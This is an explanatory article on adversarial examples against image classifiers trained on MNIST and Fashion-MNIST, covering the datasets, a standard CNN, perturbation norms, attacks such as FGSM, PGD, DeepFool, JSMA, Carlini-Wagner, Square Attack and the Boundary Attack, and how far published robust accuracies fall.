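# Adversarial examples on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST: how far the accuracy of standard CNNs and surrogate models falls under attack

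## What are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true label stays the same. For example, a person can still read a handwritten 3 with faint grey speckle added, but a neural network that classified the clean image correctly may classify the speckled one as another digit. Researchers have found adversarial examples for many kinds of data, but much of the experimental evidence comes from two small image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). An ordinary network correctly classifies about 99% of unseen MNIST images and about 92% of unseen Fashion-MNIST images, and an attack can push both figures close to zero.

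MNIST and Fashion-MNIST each contain 70,000 greyscale images in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a model receives 784 numbers per image. The files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and experimenters usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

### Where the images come from

Chris Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun made MNIST in 1994 from handwriting collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's training digits came from about 2,000 Census Bureau employees. Its test digits came from 500 high-school students and are considerably harder to classify. Training on the employees' digits and testing on the students' therefore partly measures the difference between the two groups of writers. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) retraces how the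 three researchers removed this problem. They put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, then filled each set up to 60,000 with the employees' digits. They shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it by its centre of gravity in a 28 by 28 frame. Finally, they cut the test set to 10,000 images, and the other 50,000 were lost for about 25 years.

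Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the lost digits and used them to check whether decades of experiments on the same 10,000 images had inflated the published accuracies. They found slight inflation. LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s, misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the recovered ones. The error rate rose from 0.37% to 0.53% for the more modern VGG-11 and from 0.41% to 0.51% for ResNet-18. The ranking of models hardly changed. An error rate near 1% on 10,000 images has a statistical margin of about ±0.2 percentage points, and shifts of this size are much smaller than the accuracy losses that attacks cause.

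*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes MNIST as widely considered too easy for current research and adds that people recognise essentially all of its digits. This human accuracy is useful for work on adversarial examples because people seldom dispute the true label of the image an attacker starts from.

Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), researchers at the online clothing retailer Zalando, designed *Fashion-MNIST* as a harder but equally convenient replacement for MNIST. They started with front-view thumbnails of 70,000 products, leaving out white ones, which barely stand out against the pale background. They trimmed each picture, reduced its longer side to 28 pixels by skipping rows and columns, sharpened it, padded it to a square, inverted its intensities and converted it to grey. The ten classes are T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat,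 sandals, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boots. The files have the same format as MNIST's, so an experimenter only has to change the download address in a program.

Four of those classes (T-shirt, pullover, coat and shirt) have nearly the same outline at 28 by 28 pixels, so a classifier has to rely on finer detail. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), a thesis that tests a quantum machine-learning design on both datasets, likewise attributes the difficulty of Fashion-MNIST to the more complex shapes and textures of clothing. Xiao and colleagues compared the two datasets using non-convolutional classifiers. A support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by the widest margin it can, reached 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST with the same settings. A decision tree ten levels deep reached 87.3% and 79.8%.

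### The standard CNN

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) do better on both datasets, and one small design recurs throughout the literature on attacks. It has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and one or two dense layers after them. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, sets out a compact version for Fashion-MNIST:

| Layer | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Greyscale image | 1 × 28 × 28 |
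| Convolution and ReLU | 32 filters of 3 × 3 | 32 × 28 × 28 |
| Max-pooling | Largest value in each 2 × 2 block | 32 × 14 × 14 |
| Convolution and ReLU | 64 filters of 3 × 3 | 64 × 14 × 14 |
| Max-pooling | Largest value in each 2 × 2 block | 64 × 7 × 7 |
| Dense layer | Ten weighted sums of all 3,136 values | 10 scores |

A filter is a small grid of weights. The network slides it across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position, producing a map of where a particular local pattern, such as an edge, occurs. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Pooling halves the height and width of each map. The second convolution combines the simple patterns into larger ones, and the dense layer turns the result into one score per class. Softmax converts the ten scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the network's prediction.

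Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The calculation that finds how the loss changes with each weight can also find how it changes with each pixel, and most attacks exploit this.

Durgule's network classified 91.61% of the clean test images correctly. The usual MNIST version adds a dense layer of 1,024 units before the ten outputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and obtained 99.2% accuracy. The added layer needs about 3.2 million weights if it receives the same 3,136 values, while Durgule's whole network has roughly 50,000.

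Details vary between papers. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) both use the 1,024-unit version with 5 × 5 filters, while *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) uses 3 × 3 filters and two dense layers of 200 units. The 2023 paper reports a test accuracy of 99.9%, which is hard to believe for such a simple network, because the best model in Yadav and Bottou's comparison, an ensemble of three larger networks, still misclassified 0.24% of the test images. "Standard CNN" therefore refers to a family of networks that share this general plan and are trained only on unmodified images, with no defence against attack.

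### The formal definition

Write f(x) for the class that a model assigns to an image x, and y for the true label. Suppose the model is right, so that f(x) = y. An adversarial example is then an image x + δ that meets three conditions:

- f(x + δ) ≠ y, so the model is now wrong;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the change δ is no larger than a perturbation budget ε;
- every pixel of x + δ still lies between 0 and 1, so the result is a valid image.

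Some attackers demand more and ask for one particular wrong class. Such an attack is *targeted*.

These conditions don't include human perception, so the budget ε serves as a proxy for it. If ε is small enough, no permitted change can turn a 3 into something that people would read as an 8, and any new answer from the model is an error. Mądry and colleagues choose their set of permitted changes for this reason, as a rough measure of visual similarity, and acknowledge that better measures have yet to be found.

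The size ‖δ‖ depends on the norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, sort attacks by the three that the field mostly uses:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, max |δᵢ|. Under an ℓ∞ budget an attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σ δᵢ²). An attacker can spend an ℓ2 budget on a few large changes or on many small ones.
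- The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that differ at all, whatever the size of the difference.

A budget can only be interpreted if the norm is known. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ0 norm of 784. Changing one pixel from black to white gives 1 in all three norms.

Most experiments on these datasets state an ℓ∞ budget, ε. On the stored scale of 0 to 255, ε = 0.1 allows each pixel to change by about 26 grey levels and ε = 0.3 by about 77. Mądry and colleagues use 0.3 for MNIST, which is enough to alter the image visibly. The black background can rise from 0 to 0.3 and a white stroke can fall from 1 to 0.7, but the digit stays legible because the stroke is still lighter than its surroundings. That contrast can vanish at ε = 0.5, and Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker with any larger budget can turn every image into the same uniform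 grey. No classifier can then be right on more than about one image in ten. They make this point in response to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which only a weak attack could have produced. Clothing images have more intermediate greys than digits and less contrast to spare, so smaller budgets make sense for Fashion-MNIST. Durgule uses 0.1 and 0.2.

### Measuring accuracy under attack

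Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. Images that the model misclassifies before the attack count as errors in both, so the accuracy of a standard CNN on Fashion-MNIST falls from about 92% rather than from 100%.

Worst-case accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted change produces an error. Robust accuracy, which is measured with a particular attack, is only an upper bound on it, because an adversarial example may exist that the attack missed. The choice of attack therefore matters. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and usually finds more errors. Durgule runs 20 steps of PGD from each of three random starting points and counts an image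 as correct only if none of the three runs causes an error.

Accuracy under attack also depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and observe the outputs, and sometimes cannot do even that. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with white-box attacks, which used the gradients of the network under test, and with black-box attacks, which used images computed on a separately trained copy or on a network of a different design. Measured accuracy is normally higher under black-box attacks because the attacker knows less, but the adversarial examples that a white-box attack would have found still exist.

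### The first results on MNIST

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that the model's prediction f(x + r) is l, with all pixels between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is difficult, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the model's loss on x + r with l as the label, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. Because they set no fixed budget for r, their results are distances that measure how much an image must change before the model gets it wrong.

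"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reports attacks on MNIST against simple softmax classifiers (linear models with no hidden layer), two fully connected networks with two hidden layers each, and a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. Each model's accuracy on the images made to fool it was 0%. The changes to the images were small. For the two fully connected networks, which misclassified only about 1.6% of clean test images, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged around 0.06, or about 15 grey levels out of 255, which corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7.

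Szegedy and colleagues compared these images with randomly distorted ones. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, many times larger than the adversarial changes, made the digits barely readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly. The failures therefore depend on the direction of the distortion rather than its amount, and random noise almost never has a harmful direction.

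They had no results for a convolutional network on MNIST, so their digit experiments alone don't establish anything about the standard CNN. The experiments do rule out the explanation that adversarial examples come from a flaw specific to deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) complain in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that people had often interpreted the finding this way, although linear classifiers have the same weakness.

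Computer security researchers had independently reached a similar point. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, used gradients to evade both SVMs and neural networks. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library for such attacks, includes an example adapted from that work. A linear SVM, which has no hidden layers, learns to separate 3s from 7s, and gradient descent then alters an MNIST 3 step by step until the SVM classifies it as a 7.

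### Two meanings of "surrogate"

Szegedy and colleagues also found that an image computed to mislead one network often misled others, including networks with a different architecture or different training images. An attacker without access to a model can therefore train another model on similar data, compute the altered inputs on it and then submit them to the target. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) calls this other model a *surrogate* classifier. It is also commonly called a substitute model, and it can be as hard to interpret as the target.

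In research on explanation, "surrogate" has a different meaning: a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, trained to imitate a network's predictions so that people can follow how inputs lead to outputs. Calling this model an "interpretable surrogate" avoids the confusion. Researchers usually measure its quality by fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same prediction as the network.

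One decision tree could in principle serve as both an attacker's substitute model and an interpretable surrogate, but success in one role is little evidence of success in the other. A substitute is useful to an attacker if adversarial examples that fool it also fool the target. An interpretable surrogate is useful if it agrees with the network, and high fidelity on clean images doesn't establish that the two will still agree on images an attacker has altered.

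## How are the attacks computed?

Most attacks keep the network's weights fixed and use the gradient of the loss to change the pixels so that the loss rises. They differ in how far they move the pixels, how often they recompute the gradient and how they measure the size of the change. A few attacks don't use gradients.

### One signed step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For an image x with true label y and a loss L, the altered image is

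x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel, the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel changes by ε, even those that barely affect the loss. This is sensible under an ℓ∞ limit, because changing one pixel less doesn't allow a larger change to another.

The result may contain values below 0 or above 1, so the attacker clips it to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. In MNIST images, most of the background is exactly 0, so clipping cancels any step that would make those pixels darker. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired wrong class and subtracts the signed gradient instead of adding it.

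A logistic classifier with four input pixels is small enough to attack by hand. It computes a score z = w·x + b and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for class 1. In this example, the bias b is −1.2, the true class is 1 and ε is 0.1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Original value | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gradient of the loss, (p − 1)·w | −0.76 | 0.38 | −1.13 | 0.76 |
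| FGSM change | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| New value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The original score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62, and the classifier correctly predicts class 1. The new score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.3. The probability falls to 0.43 and the prediction changes to class 0.

The score fell by 0.8, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 8). No change within the budget could lower it further, because every pixel has already moved as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the score. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this makes FGSM exact for logistic regression. They trained a logistic regression model to separate MNIST 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

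### Why a network needs repeated steps

The logistic classifier's gradient is always a multiple of w, so its signs are the same at every point and one step is enough. A network's gradient can change direction as the pixels change, because ReLU units switch on or off and max-pooling picks different values. A direction that raised the loss at the original image may therefore lower it a short distance away.

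Adding one ReLU unit to the four-pixel classifier shows the problem. The unit adds 10 · max(0, x₂ − 0.44) to the score. The second pixel starts at 0.4, so the unit is off, the score is still 0.5 and the gradient is the same as before. FGSM again raises the second pixel to 0.5, which switches the unit on and adds 0.6 to the score. The score ends at +0.3 instead of −0.3, so the attack fails.

An attack that takes four steps of 0.025 and recomputes the gradient each time moves every pixel except the second steadily to the same value as before. The second pixel rises to 0.425 and then 0.45, where the unit is on and the pixel's gradient has changed sign. The third step takes it back to 0.425 and the fourth returns it to 0.45. The final score is −0.15, so the classifier is wrong. The single step had gone past an adversarial example that was within the budget.

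### PGD

Projected gradient descent applies this idea to the whole image. (The name comes from minimisation. In an attack the steps climb the loss.) Mądry and colleagues write one step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns a point to the permitted region. For an ℓ∞ budget the full procedure is:

1. Add random noise between −ε and +ε to every pixel of the original image x and clip to [0, 1].
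2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project: reset any pixel below xᵢ − ε to xᵢ − ε, and any pixel above xᵢ + ε to xᵢ + ε.
4. Clip to [0, 1].
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Restart from new noise as often as the computing budget allows, and keep the most damaging result for each image.

An earlier method, the iterative gradient sign or basic iterative method, does the same without the random start.

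The step size α and the number of steps have to fit the budget ε. Mądry and colleagues use 40 steps of 0.01 for ε = 0.3 on MNIST. A pixel can then move at most 0.4, which is enough to reach either edge of the permitted range from its centre. The range is 0.6 wide, however, so 0.4 is not always enough to reach the far edge from an off-centre start. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), which varied ε on the same kind of network, set α to 2ε/40 for 40 steps, so that a pixel could move exactly the full width of the range. Durgule takes 20 steps of 0.25ε on Fashion-MNIST, which allows total movement of two and a half times the width, and found that the loss levelled off before the last step.

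More steps and more restarts find more errors. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 to attack an MNIST network they had trained to resist such attacks. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under a single 40-step run of PGD, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The network was the same each time, so the six-point drop comes entirely from the extra computation put into the attack.

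Nobody can check every permitted image, so a much better attack might remain undiscovered. To investigate this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They therefore conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The evidence supports this for the networks they tested, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out isolated points of much higher loss. It also provides little evidence about networks whose gradients are uninformative.

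FGSM is a reasonable approximation when ε is small, because the loss is then often close to linear across the whole permitted region. But the ε values usually used on MNIST are large.

### The nearest boundary: DeepFool

FGSM and PGD are designed to cause an error while keeping the change to the image within a fixed budget. Another family of attacks is designed to find the smallest change that causes an error. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) presents one based on the geometry of linear classifiers.

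For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary between the two classes is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. The shortest way to it runs at a right angle, and the change that gets there is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

For the original four-pixel classifier, f(x) is 0.5 and the squared weights add up to 18, so r = (−0.056, 0.028, −0.083, 0.056). Its Euclidean length is 0.5/√18, or about 0.118. FGSM would reach the same boundary at ε = 0.5/8 = 0.0625, with a Euclidean length of 0.125. DeepFool's change is therefore slightly smaller in the ℓ2 norm but larger in the ℓ∞ norm, because it alters the third pixel by 0.083.

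In a network with ten classes the boundaries are curved, and DeepFool replaces them with flat approximations. At the current image it does the following:

1. For every other class k, compute the difference in score, f′ = fₖ − f_current, and the difference in gradient, w′ = ∇fₖ − ∇f_current.
2. Estimate the distance to that class's boundary as |f′| / ‖w′‖₂.
3. Pick the class with the smallest estimate and step to its boundary, by |f′| · w′ / ‖w′‖₂².
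4. Stop if the prediction has changed. Otherwise, recompute everything at the new point.

The steps can end exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total change by 2% to cross it. An ℓ∞ version divides by the sum of the absolute values of w′ and moves every pixel by the same amount. On the four-pixel classifier, this again gives 0.0625. The method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the true minimum.

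"DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks" compares DeepFool with two earlier attacks on a small convolutional network for MNIST. It measures the size of a change as the ℓ2 norm of the change divided by that of the image. DeepFool averaged 0.20 and took 110 milliseconds per image. The penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues averaged 0.25 and took more than four seconds. FGSM took 20 milliseconds but averaged 1.0, so its changes were on average as large as the images themselves. Measuring in the ℓ2 norm is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which spreads its change over all pixels by design.

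### A few pixels: JSMA

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) keeps the number of altered pixels low and lets each one change a lot. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, start from the Jacobian, a table of derivatives ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ that records how each of the ten outputs responds to each pixel. For a target class t, they give pixel i a saliency of

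S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

provided that brightening the pixel raises the target's output and doesn't raise the combined output of the other classes. Otherwise, S(i) is 0. If F gives softmax probabilities, which always add up to 1, the second condition follows from the first. It matters if the attacker uses the logits, the ten raw scores that go into softmax.

Few single pixels pass both tests, so the MNIST version scores pairs. A pixel that strongly favours the target but also slightly helps the other classes can still qualify if its partner makes up for the flaw. The attack proceeds as follows:

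1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Add up the derivatives of each pair of available pixels and choose the pair with the highest saliency.
3. Change both pixels by θ. Papernot and colleagues use θ = +1, which turns them fully white.
4. Remove pixels that have reached 0 or 1 from the search.
5. Stop when the network predicts the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a preset maximum.

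The attack uses a second saliency map, with the signs reversed, to select pixels to darken. Papernot and colleagues report that the attack reached the chosen wrong class in 97.10% of attempts on MNIST and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. People can easily see these changes as isolated white dots, but the digit usually remains readable.

### Distance plus a penalty: Carlini and Wagner

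Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, has the same general form as the original method of Szegedy and colleagues. It minimises a sum of two terms,

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where the first keeps the change small and the second penalises any image that the network doesn't yet assign to the target class t. The main improvement is the penalty, which uses the logits Z:

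f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

With κ = 0, the penalty is the amount by which the target class's score falls below the highest score of any other class, and it reaches zero when the two scores are equal. A larger κ requires the target's score to exceed the others by at least κ, so the network misclassifies the image with high confidence.

Szegedy and colleagues used the ordinary training loss as the penalty. Near a clean image, small changes to the image barely change this loss, because the network gives one class nearly all the probability and softmax is nearly flat. The loss changes much faster closer to the boundary. A weight c large enough for the search to make progress at the start is therefore far too large later on, when the search does little to keep the distance small. Carlini and Wagner tested seven penalties on MNIST. For the easiest wrong class, the average ℓ2 distance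 was 1.94 with the logit penalty and 2.46 with the training loss.

The attacker replaces each pixel with ½(tanh(v) + 1) and searches over v, which can take any value while the pixel stays between 0 and 1. The search therefore needs no clipping and can't get stuck at a clipped pixel. The attacker also uses binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. When comparing penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each, whereas FGSM uses one gradient. They also round the result to the 256 grey levels of a real image file. Rounding can undo some of their small changes, so they correct for this with a final pixel-by-pixel search.

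The other two norms need workarounds because gradient descent works poorly on them. For ℓ0, Carlini and Wagner run the ℓ2 attack, find the altered pixel that contributes least to the error, and freeze it at its original value. They repeat this until the attack fails. For ℓ∞, they penalise only the part of each pixel's change that exceeds a threshold τ, and lower τ by 10% after each success.

They compared all three versions with earlier attacks, using the first 1,000 MNIST test images and a network with 99.5% clean accuracy. The distances below are averages for whichever wrong class was easiest to reach, and every attack in the table eventually succeeded on every image.

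| Norm | Attack | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | Carlini and Wagner | 8.5 |
| ℓ0 (pixels) | JSMA, using softmax outputs | 17 |
| ℓ0 (pixels) | JSMA, using logits | 20 |
| ℓ2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 |
| ℓ2 | DeepFool | 2.11 |
| ℓ∞ | Carlini and Wagner | 0.13 |
| ℓ∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 |
| ℓ∞ | FGSM | 0.22 |

The advantage is clear in ℓ0 and ℓ2. In ℓ∞, the simple iterative method comes within 0.01 of the one that needs far more computation, which helps explain why PGD is enough for most ℓ∞ experiments. FGSM does much worse when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. For a randomly chosen target, it succeeded on only 42% of images at any ε, while the iterative method succeeded on all images.

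### From a distance to an accuracy, and back

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD either succeeds or fails on each image within a perturbation limit ε, and the robust accuracy at that ε is the share of images the model still classifies correctly. A minimum-distance attack such as DeepFool estimates the size of the smallest perturbation that changes each image's classification, and papers usually report the mean or median. The two kinds of result are easy to convert if they use the same norm.

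The accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. For example, if five images have ℓ∞ distances of 0, 0.04, 0.09, 0.15 and 0.22, where 0 means that the model misclassified the image before any attack, accuracy is 80% with no attack, 40% at ε = 0.1 and 20% at ε = 0.2. One run therefore gives the accuracy at every budget. The average distance alone isn't enough to calculate these accuracies, because different sets of distances can have the same average.

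Running a fixed-budget attack with different budgets and recording the smallest ε that succeeds gives a distance. Carlini and Wagner did this separately for each image to obtain the FGSM figure in the table. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead chose one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images. This assigns easy images the larger ε that hard ones need, which is another reason FGSM looked so poor in their comparison.

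The search can also fail. A larger ε never weakens the best possible attack, but it can weaken FGSM, whose longer step may jump over the region of errors. In the four-pixel classifier with the extra ReLU unit, FGSM doesn't succeed at any ε. On real data, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that some images remained correctly classified even at very large ε.

Like measured robust accuracy, the distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true value. Evaluators can tighten the bound on accuracy by running several attacks and counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks used in this way.

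### Attacks without gradients

All the attacks described so far need useful gradients, which some models don't have. A decision tree compares one pixel at a time with a threshold and gives the same output for every image that ends in the same leaf. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds, so FGSM and PGD can't use it to decide how to change the image. Some defended networks also have zero or misleading gradients, even though adversarial examples exist close to the original images.

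*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by what the attacker can observe. A score-based attack uses the model's output for every class, while a decision-based attack uses only the final label. The paper puts attacks through a substitute model in a separate category.

Early score-based attacks estimated the gradient by changing the input slightly and watching the scores. Probing the pixels of a 28 by 28 image one at a time takes 784 extra queries for a single estimate, and on a tree nearly all of the differences would be zero. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient and used random search. They measure progress by the margin, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other, which turns negative when the model is wrong. For an ℓ∞ budget the attack runs as follows:

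1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, each randomly +ε or −ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and add either +2ε or −2ε to all of its pixels.
3. Bring every pixel back to within ε of its original value and clip to [0, 1].
4. Keep the new image if its margin is smaller than before, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat until the model is wrong or the queries run out.

The jump of 2ε leaves each pixel in the square at the edge of its permitted range after step 3, where successful ℓ∞ changes usually lie. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If the first ones cover 10% of an MNIST image, they are 9 pixels wide, and by the end of 10,000 queries the attack is altering single pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes and squares because they found convolutional networks especially sensitive to them. The attack can run on any model that returns scores, but a decision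 tree may not share the sensitivity that helps make the attack efficient on convolutional networks.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues needs only the label. It begins with an image that the model already gets wrong, typically pure random noise, and walks towards the original while staying on the wrong side of the boundary:

1. Draw a random direction and take a small step in it, keeping the distance to the original image constant.
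2. If the model is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
3. If the model is wrong there too, keep the new image. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.
4. Adjust the step sizes and repeat until no further progress is possible.

The target success rate for sideways steps is about half. Over a small enough region, the nearby boundary is roughly flat, so about half of all random sideways steps should stay on the wrong side of it. If far fewer do, the steps are too long. For a targeted attack, the walk starts from a real image of the desired class.

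The Boundary Attack is a minimum-distance attack. Brendel and colleagues compared it with gradient attacks on 1,000 MNIST images, using the same network design as Carlini and Wagner. They report the median squared change per pixel, which converts to ℓ2 distances of about 1.3 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 1.7 for the Boundary Attack, 1.8 for DeepFool and 5.7 for a one-step gradient attack. An attacker who sees only the predicted labels can therefore find changes close in size to those found by an attacker who knows all the network's weights.

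A decision-based attack that moves in small steps needs many queries, because each query returns only a label. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that black-box attacks that minimise the distance to the original image need significantly more queries than those with a fixed perturbation budget. Later decision-based methods try to use fewer. *ADBA* (2024) describes one that compares two directions at the same trial distance. If the label changes in only one of them, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't have to locate the boundary exactly in either.

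An attacker may learn nearly as much from a single decision tree's labels as from its scores. A tree ten levels deep has at most 1,024 leaves, so most small changes to an image leave its scores the same, and the others make them jump. Square Attack discards every update that leaves the margin unchanged, so it makes progress only when a square pushes a pixel across one of the tree's thresholds. An ensemble that averages many trees has many more possible scores, which give a score-based attack more information.

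## How far does a standard CNN's accuracy fall?

A standard CNN's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST can fall from about 92% to 0% when a white-box attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1. On MNIST, the attacker needs a budget of about 0.3 per pixel to lower accuracy from 99% to below 1%. Both results are worse than random guessing, which would get about 10% right. Published accuracies for undefended networks under attack range from 0% to more than 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the attacks. All attacks below are white-box, and budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm unless stated otherwise.

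### Fashion-MNIST

Accuracy fell furthest in Durgule's experiment on the compact network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. Durgule trained it with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for up to 75 passes through the training images, stopping early if accuracy on clean validation images did not improve for five passes. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1 with no further rescaling. Many programs also subtract the mean pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the perturbation that an ε of 0.1 represents unless the experimenter converts it.

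The network's clean accuracy was 91.61%. Under 20-step PGD with three random starts, it classified none of the 10,000 test images correctly at either ε = 0.1 or ε = 0.2.

Accuracy can't fall below zero, so this result is the network's worst-case accuracy on these images. AutoAttack, which Durgule suggests for future work, couldn't change it. Because the network classified none of the 10,000 images correctly, it is unlikely to get more than about 0.03% right on new images of the same kind. However, the result comes from a single small architecture. Durgule repeated the experiments with three random seeds but gives only one accuracy for each setting.

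Durgule also recorded how quickly the attack caused misclassifications, using 3,000 test images that the network had classified correctly and one random start per image at ε = 0.1. Failures peaked sharply at the first update, when an image has random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel plus one signed step of 0.025, or about six grey levels. The count doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the step, but the step probably causes most of the failures, because much heavier random noise left about half the digits correctly classified in Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiments. If so, a budget well below 0.1 would already reduce accuracy substantially on Fashion-MNIST.

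Other published figures for this dataset are much higher. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Chowdhury (2025) attacked small CNNs with FGSM at ε = 0.1. Accuracy fell from 87.27% to 60.45% on Fashion-MNIST and from 86.22% to 65.87% on MNIST. These figures deserve little weight because the MNIST network was probably poorly trained. A CNN normally reaches about 99% on MNIST, and 86.22% is lower than the 87.3% that Xiao and colleagues got from a decision tree ten levels deep.

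Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, report that the accuracy of a ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with shortcut connections, fell from 96.56% to 58.17% on MNIST under FGSM. The result is almost no evidence of how robust the network is, because Rahman and Eisty adjusted the attacks by hand, aiming for an accuracy of at least 40% that was also at least 30% below the clean figure. They were testing a method that picks out the altered images most likely to expose a network's errors, and a collection in which nearly every image caused an error would have been useless for that test.

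On Fashion-MNIST, their networks lost only 17 to 20 percentage points of accuracy, which falls short of their own target. So their results can't show which dataset is more fragile either.

| Network, Fashion-MNIST | Attack | Norm | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer CNN (Durgule) | PGD, 20 steps, 3 starts | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 91.61% | 0% |
| Same network | PGD, 20 steps, 3 starts | ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 91.61% | 0% |
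| Small CNN (Chowdhury) | FGSM | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 87.27% | 60.45% |
| ResNet-20 (Rahman and Eisty) | FGSM | ℓ∞ | tuned by hand | 89.58% | 69.42% |
| ResNet-20 (Rahman and Eisty) | JSMA | ℓ0 | tuned by hand | 89.58% | 71.89% |
| VGG-16 (Rahman and Eisty) | FGSM | ℓ∞ | tuned by hand | 92.67% | 75.28% |
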